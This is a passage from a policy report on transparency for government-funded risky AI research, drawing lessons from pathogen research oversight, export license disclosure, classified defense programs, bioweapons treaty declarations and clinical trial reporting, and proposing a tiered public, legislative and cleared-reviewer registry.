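There is no good evidence that either has appeared. ASPR's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, the page where the health department describes the new system, named no review body and listed no projects two days after the October deadline. In early December the agency was still saying that details would come later. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for the school's researchers, still had the policy on its watch list and recorded no NIH guidance under it. But its latest entry dates from November 16, the day before the guidance was due,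 so it can't show that NIH missed the deadline. The policy also gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance, so an agency that had published nothing by November could argue that it wasn't late.

The delay affects researchers as well as readers. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page, all research the agency identified as potential DGOF in 2025 remains paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The page doesn't list these projects, some of which have probably been idle for more than a year.

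The U.S. Government summary of the policy says the policy will improve transparency through a "public-facing" review body. That could mean a searchable list of decisions or just a website describing the body's mission. The policy requires the body to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but doesn't specify who should receive this information.

### What health officials kept to themselves

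Under the previous system, officials also knew more than the public did. In January 2026, GAO published an audit of how four health agencies review the risks of pathogen research: NIH, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The auditors compared what the agencies told other parts of government with what they told the public.

The health department was already compiling inventories of its dual-use research twice a year, which gave the government something like a registry of risky pathogen research that the public couldn't read. In December 2024, the department's agencies reported to the president's homeland security adviser on the projects they supported, the risks reviewers had identified, and the precautions in place or proposed.

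NIH officials told the auditors that 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involve listed agents, a figure the agency had not published. FDA officials said their agency had not turned down any pathogen project because of its risks. ASPR and the FDA said that, as of December 2024, they had funded no dual-use research of concern or research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. It is hard to see how an attacker could use any of these facts, but a member of Congress could use them to ask, for example, whether the FDA receives no risky proposals or just never refuses them.

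The public record was better for the few projects that went to the whole department for review. ASPR's website describes all four, which came from NIH. Researchers changed three of them, or removed parts, to make them acceptable for funding, and the department did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but found no feasible, safer way to answer the same scientific question. Publishing these findings lets skeptics dispute them. Outsiders had no comparable account of what reviewers decided about the much larger group of projects that did not go to the whole department.

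FDA officials said they did not publish more because nobody required them to. ASPR and NIH officials pointed out that their websites already described the review criteria. CDC officials raised security and proprietary information as matters to consider when choosing what to publish. They and the ASPR officials supported releasing general information, and suggested the total numbers of projects reviewed and of projects rejected because of risk. The main obstacle seems to have been that the agencies had no duty to publish, which is a good reason for the law to specify which fields of an AI registry are public.

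GAO recommended that the department publish and regularly update the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that all DGOF research was suspended and that, once the new policy was in place, it would "ensure public transparency" about the scope of such research and the precautions. In 2023, GAO had asked it to publish more about who sits on the department-level review and how they apply the criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with that request either, and by December 2025 it had not published the additional information.

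GAO's recommendation is narrower than Section 6. It covers outcomes and totals, "as appropriate", but not a list of awards. The auditors examined written procedures without checking whether agencies followed them, and they did not look at subawards, the money that one institution passes on to another. A published total based on the same procedures could therefore miss risky work at a partner laboratory.

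### How an export license works

Export licensing has the opposite starting point. Here confidentiality is the rule, and Congress has recently made a narrow exception for itself.

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technical knowledge to a foreign recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licenses for most dual-use goods. For example, a company that wants to sell advanced computer chips to a laboratory in China first looks up the chips on the government's control list, which gives each type of item a classification number and a reason for control, such as national security. The company then checks whether that reason requires a license for China, and whether further restrictions apply to the laboratory or its intended use of the chips.

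If the sale needs a license, the company submits an application that describes the chips, their value, the buyer and the planned use. The bureau can consult the Defense, State and Energy departments, and senior officials settle disagreements among them. The bureau may approve the sale, often with conditions, deny it, or return the application without a decision. American officials sometimes conduct end-use checks, visiting the buyer before or after the shipment to see whether the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said it would be.

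A file of this kind shows who is involved in a risky AI project, what they are working with, and what they plan to do with it, which is most of what a reviewer would want to know. But the company has a stronger claim to privacy than a grant recipient does, because it is spending its own money and a competitor who saw the file could learn its prices and approach its customers. A university that accepts public money for research has already agreed to some publicity, and NIH and NSF have published the basic facts of such awards for decades.

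### The secrecy rule and the exception for Congress

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold information it obtains in connection with a license application, including the application, the license and the decision. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a general right to request federal records, does not override this rule. The secretary of commerce may release the information only after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

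The act treats Congress differently. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can obtain license information on request. The committee may not disclose anything a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Legislators still have to know what to ask for, and a committee that has never heard of a sale is unlikely to request the paperwork.

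A short law of August 2025, Public Law 119-34, partly solves that problem. U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Department to send a report at least once a year without waiting for a request. For each application, the report must give:

- the name of the applicant
- a brief description of the item, with its classification number and the reason for control where these apply
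- the name and location of the end user
- an estimated value
- the decision
- the date of submission

The report must also give the date, place and result of end-use checks, along with overall statistics on the applications.

The law covers a fairly small group of recipients. Each must be located in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, and must also appear on either the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted organizations or its list of military end users. The report would include a sale to a listed Chinese chipmaker, but not a sale to a Chinese company on neither list or to a listed company in Singapore, which is not under an arms embargo.

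Only the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees receive the report. The law exempts everything except the overall statistics from public disclosure, and the department must leave out anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation. Even the statistics may not reach the public, because the law allows their release but doesn't require it.

The report doesn't have to include the reason for each decision, any conditions on the license, or any disagreement between departments. A committee would therefore have to request the file to learn that the Commerce Department had approved a sale over the Pentagon's objection. The new report makes the older right to request information more useful, because legislators can see which files exist.

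The first report was due on August 19, 2026. The law makes the duty subject to available funding and does not require the department or the committees to announce that a report has arrived, so the public has no assured way to learn whether the department met the deadline. An AI disclosure law could easily fix this by requiring a public notice of each confidential report's date and number of entries. The public could then see whether a deadline was missed without learning anything about individual projects.

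### Totals that hide the important part

European governments publish more about exports. The EU's export control regulation requires the European Commission to publish an annual report with specific information on cyber-surveillance tools, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. The June 2026 report gives totals by type of item and by destination. Human Rights Watch has complained that this format hides which surveillance tools go where.

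A hypothetical example illustrates the complaint. Suppose EU governments approve 20 licenses, ten for phone interception systems and ten for software that extracts data from seized phones. Ten of the 20 are for country A, where the police follow strict rules, and ten are for country B, where they arrest journalists. A report with only these four totals would be accurate, but it would be the same whether country B received all ten interception systems, none, or any number in between. A reader who wanted to object to interception systems going to country B couldn't tell whether any had.

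A good argument for the cautious format is that some of these products have so few sellers that a line showing one interception system for one country might identify the seller and the customer to anyone in the trade. The regulation also requires member states to take account of commercial secrets, personal data and national security when they supply figures.

The United Kingdom goes further by publishing an annual report and more frequent license data, which show the types of goods it approved or refused for each destination without naming the exporters. The European totals don't link types of equipment to countries in this way. British exporters have continued to sell arms and surveillance equipment under this system for years, though this doesn't prove that the disclosures do them no harm.

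An AI registry could easily repeat the European mistake. A funder might publish the number of awards for each risky ability in one table and the number for each university in another, so outsiders couldn't tell which university was working on automated hacking. If a government will publish only totals, it should at least publish them for combinations of categories, such as ability and funding agency, and merge only the categories that would expose a genuine secret.

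### A model entry for an AI award

Tiered disclosure gives the public, legislators and cleared reviewers different amounts of detail about the same project. Cleared reviewers are experts the government has vetted to read sensitive material, and they should have no stake in the project. The pathogen policy and the export law both use roughly these tiers, but the pathogen policy leaves out legislators and the export law gives the public almost nothing.

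As an example of how an entry could work, suppose a civilian agency gives a university $6 million over three years to build an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. To confirm that a flaw is real, the system writes a working attack and runs it against a copy of the software. The researchers plan to spend $1.2 million on computing, which would buy about 9 × 10²³ operations at $2 per chip-hour. A control equipment manufacturer contributes $500,000 and some of its confidential code.

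| Field | Public | Legislators | Cleared reviewers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, university, lead researcher, amount, dates | Everything | Everything | Everything | Award databases already publish these facts |
| Office and official responsible | Both | Both | Both | People with questions need somebody to ask |
| Purpose | Finds flaws by writing test attacks, then repairs them | Also the kinds of equipment under study | Full proposal | The aim is safe to publish, but the detailed methods may not be |
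| Why the project is reportable | "Could help attackers find flaws" | Summary of the risk assessment | Full risk assessment | Readers need to know the concern, but not the easiest way to cause harm |
| Computing | Between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations | Planned amount and cost | Also the machines, their location and the schedule | The range shows the scale; the location could help a thief |
| Private partner | Name and $500,000 contribution | Also the terms of the agreement | Also a description of the code | The public should know who else pays, but the code is a trade secret |
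| Review decision | Approved with changes, and the date | The changes and any dissent | Reviewers' full comments | Legislators need the reasons in order to question the decision |
| Safeguards | No release of the model before testing | Conditions of the award and whether the university has met them | Full security plan | The full plan would show a thief what to get around |
| Test results | Whether the model crossed the danger threshold | Scores | Test questions and sample outputs | Developers could train on published tests, and outputs may contain attacks |
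| Flaws found | Number repaired | Also the number not yet repaired | Also their severity and the type of equipment | Details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers |
| Withheld information | Which fields, on what ground, until when | Also a written explanation | The withheld material | Readers can challenge only the secrecy they know about |

The purpose field should state that the project's software writes test attacks. Funders will be most tempted to be vague in this field. Writing only that the project "improves the resilience of water infrastructure" would be true and attract no attention, but it would omit the reason the project is in the registry. Security researchers already know that software can write test attacks, so disclosing that this project does so reveals little. The techniques that make the attacks succeed are more sensitive and should stay confidential, since only the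 cleared reviewers need them.

The computing field gives a range because an exact figure would help competitors more than the public. Steps of ten are precise enough for a forecaster who wants to know whether university projects are growing. The range would also hide small changes in the plan, so the university would have to update the public entry only if the project moved into a higher range. Legislators get the exact figure because they may want to compare it with the budget.

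Readers could use this entry in different ways. The manager of a water utility could call the program office to ask whether the project had tested the kind of equipment the utility uses. A senator who saw that 40 flaws remained unrepaired could ask the agency why the manufacturer was taking so long. A cleared reviewer could read the sample outputs and notice that the system had begun, without anyone planning it, to write attacks that also worked on power plants.

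The registry should not contain the trained model, the working attacks or the exact location of each unrepaired flaw, even in its highest tier. This information would make the database worth stealing, and a central database of every government-funded hacking tool would create a larger risk than most of the projects in it. The university needs to keep the model secure, and it should send the details of each flaw directly to the manufacturer that can repair it. Reviewers who need to see an attack can do so at the university.

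### Rules for withholding

An AI registry could reasonably start with the five grounds for withholding in the July 2026 pathogen policy: national security, the safety and security of the research, confidential business information, sensitive personal information and intellectual property. The policy applies them to a whole yearly report, which gives officials wide discretion. An AI registry could apply them to each field separately. If the manufacturer's code is a trade secret, the agency can withhold the description of the code, but it has no reason to withhold the manufacturer's name, the amount the agency paid or the test results.

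Each withheld field also needs a review date. The number of unrepaired flaws is sensitive while attackers can use it, but almost harmless once the manufacturer has fixed the flaws. Without a review date, the field will probably stay confidential, because publishing it takes work and nobody at the agency gains from it. The pathogen policy sets no such dates.

Secrecy in the registry also has to match what the government publishes elsewhere. Suppose an agency hides a university's name but shows an award of $6,012,450 with a start date of September 1. Anyone could search USAspending for that amount and date and quickly find the name. Hiding it would add no security and would make the agency look as if it had something to hide. Before withholding a field, officials should check whether it is already public. If the information is dangerous, they have to deal with the other databases too.

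The export law, with a few changes, is a good model for the legislators' tier. It names the committees, requires regular reports whether or not they ask for them, and protects the confidentiality of the contents. An AI law could also require the reports to give reasons for each decision, and send them to the committees that oversee the funding agencies. It could copy the older rule that a full committee may release confidential material when secrecy is contrary to the national interest. Companies will worry about leaks, but without some power of release, a committee that found a reckless project could do little more than object in private.

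The hardest choice is who decides what to withhold. The university and its partner have a commercial interest in secrecy, and the funding agency may want to avoid embarrassment, so none of them should have the last word. The law could specify in advance which fields are public, let the agency request exceptions in writing, and have the cleared reviewers check a sample. The pathogen policy already lets its review body audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers deny that their work is risky. At that rate, an AI registry with 400 withheld fields would have up to 100 checks a year, which a small staff could manage. Reviewers should be able to order the publication of any field that an agency withheld without good reason.

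## Covering military and classified research

Withholding a field from a registry entry still reveals that the project exists. Defense and intelligence agencies sometimes keep even that secret, so a registry needs separate rules for them. By the official count, the Defense Department funds about a fifth of federal AI research, so excluding these agencies would make the registry simpler but would omit a substantial share of the research.

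### What the Pentagon publishes about its research

The Pentagon describes much of its research in some detail. With each year's budget request, it publishes thousands of pages of budget exhibits, mainly for the congressional committees that decide its funding. The exhibits are organized by program element, a group of related projects with its own number and budget. A summary table, the R-1, lists the program elements and their amounts. Longer exhibits, the R-2 and R-2A, describe the work under each one. For weapons in later stages of development, further exhibits list the main contractors and the schedule.

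Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, runs a program to build AI agents that find and repair flaws in military aircraft software. The entry for this invented program, which follows a real format, would start with a paragraph on the program's purpose. Last year's spending, this year's budget and next year's request, say $12 million, $25 million and $31 million, would appear next to that paragraph. Short lists would give the results so far and the next steps, such as testing the agents on the flight software of two aircraft. A final sentence would explain why the budget is rising.

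An outsider could learn from this that the program exists and is growing, and how big it is. A year later, they could check whether the tests took place. The exhibits usually come out months before Congress votes on the money, whereas an NSF award becomes public only once the agency has committed the funds. But exhibits for early research don't have to name the companies and universities doing the work. Like NSF's record for OMAI, this record would leave out computing power and the risk of misuse.

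Award notices supply some of the missing names. For contracts above a threshold of several million dollars, the Pentagon posts a daily notice with the company, the amount, the place of work and a sentence or two on the purpose. Smaller contracts appear on USAspending after the 90-day delay. Notices are hard to match to exhibits because each exhibit covers a whole program rather than a single contract, and no common number reliably links the two. DARPA's public calls for proposals help because they can describe a program's technical goals over dozens of pages. A patient reader can sometimes reconstruct a program from the call, the exhibit and a few notices. A registry could make this work unnecessary by including the program element number in each entry.

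### What it withholds

Some lines in the R-1 have a code name and an amount but no public description. The military services also have a line called "Classified Programs", a single sum for work they won't itemize. In the Air Force's research budget, this line has totaled well over $10 billion a year, more than twice the official estimate for AI research across the government. Outsiders can't tell how much of it pays for AI.

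Special access programs have tighter rules than other classified work. Even a person with a top secret clearance needs separate permission to learn about each one. The Pentagon publicly acknowledges some of these programs and treats the existence of others as secret.

Congress has given itself something like a registry of special access programs. By March 1 each year, the defense secretary must send the defense committees a report that includes the programs' descriptions, milestones and costs. The Pentagon can't start a new program until 30 days after notifying the committees. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary can waive the ordinary report but must still inform the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. The law covers all kinds of military technology, so a committee interested in AI would have to pick out the relevant programs itself.

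### Counting military AI contracts

Researchers outside the government have tried to measure the Pentagon's AI work from public contracts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, counts 1,743 new federal AI contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, whose potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department had 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9% of the potential value.

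Denford and colleagues searched contract data compiled by the company Leadership Connect for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This search would miss a contract for "autonomous target recognition" or "machine learning for sonar", as well as any contract whose description consists of administrative codes. Classified contracts are not in public data. The count also leaves out grants, which pay for much of the Pentagon's university research. Denford and colleagues discuss several types of contract but never mention other transaction agreements (OTAs), so it is unclear whether the figures include any.

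The potential value, by contrast, overstates spending on AI. It is the most that agencies could spend, and they had committed only about 8% of it. A ten-year services contract that mentions AI among a dozen other tasks counts in full. Adding up contract limits can also count the same money several times. If ten companies compete for orders under a shared limit of $1 billion, and each company's record shows the whole limit, the sum is $10 billion. Contracts that set the price order by order account for most of the potential value in the Brookings data, so a few of them could have a large effect on the total.

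The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts, 76% of the number of contracts, and 20% of federal AI research funding in the official estimate for fiscal 2025. The funding share is the best guide to how much of a research registry would be military, although it probably leaves out a good deal of classified work. The 98.9% mostly reflects how the Pentagon writes its contracts, and includes a lot of ordinary purchasing, such as software and technical services.

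### Agreements outside the procurement rules

The Pentagon's growing use of other transaction agreements (OTAs) makes the record harder to read. Standard contracts follow many federal rules on matters such as cost accounting and intellectual property. Under an OTA, officials and the company can write their own terms, which attracts companies that would otherwise avoid military work. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts the Pentagon's commitments under OTAs at over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. Over $16 billion of the 2024 total was for prototypes, and the rest was for production.

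The total excludes OTAs for basic and applied research, the ones most relevant to a research registry. Still, many AI projects count as prototypes, because the legal definition includes a proof of concept or a new military use of commercial technology. The numbers will probably keep rising. In March 2025 the defense secretary made OTAs the default for programs on the Pentagon's special track for buying software, and in April the president told the department to prefer them more generally.

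About half of the prototype money in fiscal 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, although their share fell to 43% in fiscal 2024. A consortium is a group of companies, universities and nonprofits interested in an area of technology. The Pentagon signs an agreement with the group, and a management organization sends the Pentagon's requests to the members and distributes the project money. One of these managers, Advanced Technology International, received $15.5 billion in OTA money over the four years, more than any other recipient. It passed most of this on to others, so a reader who saw only its name would not know who was doing the research.

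Since June 2022 the federal contract database has had fields for the consortium member that does the work. GAO checked 2,431 records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 of them, or 16%, still named the consortium's manager instead. This happens because when officials add a project by modifying an existing agreement, the database copies the details of the original award, and they can't enter a new name unless they give the project its own award number. The officials who manage the agreements have the right names in their files, so a registry with a separate entry for each project would solve most of the problem without revealing any military secrets.

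Direct agreements name the company but can be just as vague about the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes four OTAs from mid-2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI described the work in one sentence, as prototypes of frontier AI for both combat and administration, and listed just under $2 million committed at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. Adding up the four ceilings and reporting $800 million of military AI research would have greatly overstated the amount committed at that point.

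The notice did not list the uses the agreement allowed, and those later mattered more than the money. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labeled the company a supply chain risk. The public learned about this disagreement because it became a political fight. A registry entry for a military AI award should include the permitted uses, at least in general terms.

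### Lists the Pentagon keeps for itself

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of the AI systems they use, but the Defense Department doesn't have to. Its AI office did compile a first inventory in 2021, which listed 685 projects but left out classified work and anything paid for from operating budgets. GAO reviewed the effort in 2022 and found that the office had no complete plan for finishing it.

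The Pentagon has since compiled a classified list. When GAO chose examples for its 2026 study, it found civilian ones in the public inventories, but for the Pentagon it used a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. The count doesn't show that the Pentagon's AI work has shrunk since 2021, because one activity on the newer list might cover several projects on the older one. GAO then discussed some of the military projects by name in a public report, including Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, so some of the entries are safe to publish. The Pentagon could reply that a complete list would show an adversary its priorities and gaps, even if each entry looked harmless by itself. That is a fair reason to withhold the complete list, but it hardly justifies withholding every entry.

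Research that defense contractors choose for themselves is also missing from the public record. Large contractors recover much of the cost through the prices of their government contracts, so taxpayers pay for the research even though no agency made an award for it. To recover the cost, major contractors have to send project summaries to a Pentagon database, which is closed to the public because the summaries contain trade secrets.

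GAO found in a 2020 report on this independent research that the Pentagon made little use of the summaries in its planning. The database was awkward to search and did not record which of the Pentagon's technology priorities a project served, so an official who wanted to know what contractors were doing in AI would have had to work it out from the descriptions. A registry could include this research by adding a few fields to the form companies already fill in, with the technical details visible only to government readers.

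### Defense research that other countries can read about

Governments already share some information on military research with potential enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but allows research on defenses against them. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on an enormous scale. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), to reduce suspicion. In 1991 they added a form on biodefense programs to these declarations.

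UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*, from the UN disarmament office, shows what a government has to declare. It must state whether it has any biodefense research programs, and for each one give:

- the aims, the main activities, and the total funding with its source
- the share of the money that goes to companies, universities and other outside institutions, with a summary of their work
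- a chart of who reports to whom

Another form covers each facility that devotes a substantial part of its resources to biodefense. The government gives the facility's address, laboratory space, staff numbers and funding, and lists the papers the facility published in the past year. The government also describes the work done there, including the microorganisms studied and any outdoor tests of biological aerosols. A country with no biodefense program declares that it has none.

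Much of this would transfer easily to AI. A government could declare its military AI programs, their funding and their main contractors, and report computing power instead of laboratory space. However, computing power could become a worse guide to risk if developers learn to reach a given ability with less of it. Floor area is already a worse guide than it was in the 1980s, because modern biotechnology lets researchers do dangerous work in smaller laboratories.

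Participation has been disappointing but is improving. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on the treaty negotiations, counts 113 declarations in 2024, a record at the time. The treaty had 189 members by the following summer. Most of the declarations are closed to the public. The UN posts a declaration on its open site only if the government consents, according to UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026). In 2023, only 31 of 104 countries consented.

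### What diplomats and experts think of the declarations

The 2023 figures come from researchers at Johns Hopkins. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 53 people, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. Most of the delegation interviews were with regular participants, so the sample leans toward countries that take the system seriously. Even so, many interviewees worried about missing or inaccurate information. Several thought that governments share only what they want to, and interviewees doubted that a government would declare anything incriminating or anything others couldn't already find out.

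According to a US report described by The Washington Times (2022), China has filed declarations every year since 1989 without disclosing that it once had an offensive weapons program. If the report is right, a country can file every year and still leave out something this important.

The interviewees also complained that hardly anyone reads the declarations closely. The small UN unit that collects them reports how many countries took part, but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyze the contents. Governments can submit in any of six languages, and one interviewee recalled an estimate that translating everything would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. If a government spots something odd, it has no established way to ask about it except a formal consultation, which might look like an accusation. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025),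 a catalog of possible reforms from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore covers procedures and institutions for analyzing information as well as ways to collect it.

Delegates did see some benefits. For example, filling in the forms helped them find out what their own government was doing, because the work was spread over many agencies. Some governments currently restrict a whole declaration because of a few sensitive parts, and Shearer and colleagues heard that some may not know that theirs is restricted. To increase openness, several delegations suggested withholding only the sensitive parts. The United States already files a public version and a restricted one, a simple form of tiered disclosure.

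Changing the system is slow because every member must agree. In August 2026, Russia was still pressing for a proposal to cover military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Several people interviewed at Johns Hopkins had considered the proposal politically motivated. The next round of talks is due to open on December 7, 2026.

### The projects missing from the American declarations

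The United States has had its own omissions. On September 4, 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed three secret American projects in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. They reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb in a project called Clear Vision. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. The Pentagon was also planning to make a more potent strain of anthrax to check whether the vaccine it gave soldiers would work against that strain. Tests of the bomb and the factory used only harmless substitutes for real germs.

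US declarations under the treaty had mentioned neither the bomb nor the factory, although members had agreed in 1991 to provide "detailed information" on biodefense programs every year. There was less to declare about the anthrax strain because it was still only a plan.

RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive. At a Pentagon briefing, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke argued that the treaty permits defensive work with small quantities of an agent, that lawyers had reviewed the projects, and that officials had briefed Congress. When a reporter asked why the government had kept the work secret, Clarke replied that some countries were "trying to do very bad things" and that "the less information we give them about it, the better", according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), a State Department publication.

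This is a better defense of the projects' legality than of their absence from the declarations. The CBMs are not legally binding, so the omission didn't by itself break the treaty. The forms also allow a narrow reading, since a government has to summarize only its "principal" activities and list only facilities with a "substantial" biodefense role. But a model of a germ bomb is the sort of thing that would alarm another country, and a declaration that leaves it out can't do much to prevent suspicion.

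Officials disagreed about whether the bomb project was legal. CIA and White House lawyers considered it defensive, while a State Department official argued that the treaty's ban on weapons covered even a partial model. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as biodefense.

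Officials also disagreed about how secrecy affected policy. Weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to disclose certain defensive research sites and open them to inspection. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting projects like these was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection, but then listed the exposure of American biodefense capabilities among the objections to the draft.

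Openness would not have removed all suspicion. Elisa Harris of the University of Maryland pointed out that the Pentagon learned about the anthrax strain because Russian scientists had described it at a conference and published their results in a journal. American officials were still worried enough to plan a copy of their own. But because the work was public, they could ask Russia for a sample and discuss the results with its scientists.

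### Three ways to include secret research

A government could publish only the total it spends on classified AI research, without describing any project. The United States already does this for intelligence, under a 2007 law that requires the director of national intelligence to publish the total budget of the main intelligence program each year. The figure for fiscal 2024 was $76.5 billion. An enemy would learn very little from a single total for AI, but outsiders could see how much the rest of the registry leaves out and whether that amount is growing. They could not use the total to find a particular project. The Nevada germ factory, for example, reportedly cost about $1.6 million, which is too little to notice in any rounded defense total.

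**Delayed publication.** Each classified project could have an entry that becomes public on a fixed date. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials normally had to set a declassification date within ten years, or within 25 for more sensitive information. Ten years is too long for AI. A model from 2016 is mostly of historical interest today, and a list of military AI projects from that year would not help a forecaster or a legislator who wanted to change a decision.

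Publishing registry entries on classified projects after three to five years would be more useful than a longer delay, and in many cases still safe, because AI methods spread and go out of date quickly. Some details would need to stay secret for longer. A flaw that an AI system finds in a fighter jet's software could remain dangerous for as long as the jet is in service. The registry could disclose the project and its purpose after five years but withhold the flaw for thirty.

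With a five-year delay, the government would have had to disclose Clear Vision within a few years of its end in 2000, but it would have had time to prepare an explanation. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told Miller and colleagues that when a secret program is exposed, others interpret it as harshly as possible. Officials who know an entry will become public also have a reason to think about how the project will look.

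**A classified annex for legislators.** The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could give the relevant committees a complete list of their classified AI projects, with the same fields as the public registry. Of the three options, only this one would show individual projects to an outside reader while they could still be stopped. The yearly reports on special access programs show that it is feasible. An AI annex would also have to cover ordinary classified research, which those reports leave out, and should mark the projects that meet the registry's definition of risky work.

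The weakness of a classified annex is that legislators can't ask independent scientists about a project unless those scientists have clearances. According to the CIA, officials had briefed the appropriate committees on its work, but the public argument about whether the work was legal began only after the *Times* story. An annex would also give foreign governments no reassurance.

The 2001 projects also show why one office would need to compile the annex. The Pentagon had not told the White House about its germ factory, and officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House did not know the full scope of the secret research. Separate briefings by each agency would have left the same gap. The office would need the authority to demand entries from every agency, and it would give the annex to both the White House and Congress.

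The annex should probably come first, because the other two options depend on it. Officials need a list of classified AI research before they can publish a reliable total or release old entries. With that list, calculating a yearly total would take almost no extra work, and officials could give each entry a release date when they write it. The Pentagon's classified list of AI activities already contains some of the information needed, and government auditors have read it without any apparent harm to security.

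## Getting complete and accurate entries

Public registries and classified annexes both depend on people filing honest entries on time. Experience in other fields suggests that many people won't, even when the law requires it.

If a professor spends three hours writing the registry entry for a new AI award, the benefits go to forecasters, legislators and anyone the project might one day harm. The program officer at the funding agency also gains little from chasing a late entry. Missing entries are hard to notice because they leave readers nothing to check, whereas someone who knows a project can spot a false statement in its entry. Governments have the same problem with reports they promise each other. Only about 60% of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed their yearly declarations in 2024.

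### The duty to report clinical trials

The best measurements come from medicine, because anyone can download every entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of medical experiments on people, and researchers can count the late ones. A 2007 law requires sponsors, the organizations in charge of trials, to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. They must also submit a summary of each trial's results within a year of the last measurement of its main outcome. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial that breaks the rules. For years people disagreed about which trials the law covered, and the health department didn't publish a clarifying rule until late 2016.

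The first trials under that rule came due in January 2018. Two years later, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured how often sponsors had complied, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded the records of all 316,342 trials in the registry and used its own fields to identify 4,209 that the law covered and whose deadline had passed by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of these (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9%) on time, and had submitted none for the other 1,523.

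After adjustment for other differences between the trials, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest, probably because large sponsors employ people to do this work. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. That is a bad sign for a registry that would depend on government agencies and national laboratories to report on themselves.

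DeVito and colleagues also had to leave out some trials because the registry keeps confidential whether a trial belongs to certain kinds of application to the FDA, which sometimes determines whether the law applies. An AI registry that hid why a project was or was not reportable would prevent outside checks in the same way.

In its latest official figure, from April 2026, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for full reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. According to TranspariMED, the FDA has to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it, so it has no exact count.

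Both figures are better than the 36.2% that were missing in September 2019, but neither gives the share that reported on time, so they don't prove that sponsors have become more punctual. In 2019, no trial under the new rule could be more than about 20 months overdue. By 2026, some sponsors had had eight years to catch up, so the share with results would have risen even if everyone were as slow as before.

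The FDA has barely used its powers to enforce the reporting of trial results. At $10,000 a day, a sponsor whose results were a year late would owe $3.65 million. But the agency's enforcement record, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, listed eight formal notices in July 2026 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex. The agency has sent more preliminary warnings, 232 between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that when campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish these warnings but refused to impose penalties, citing its discretion.

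### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration can also affect what researchers conclude. A heart trial might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other things. If a drug does nothing and the researchers test 20 unrelated measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. Researchers who can choose the main outcome afterwards can present that lucky result as what the trial was designed to test. Registration makes this harder by requiring them to name the main outcome publicly before they publish.

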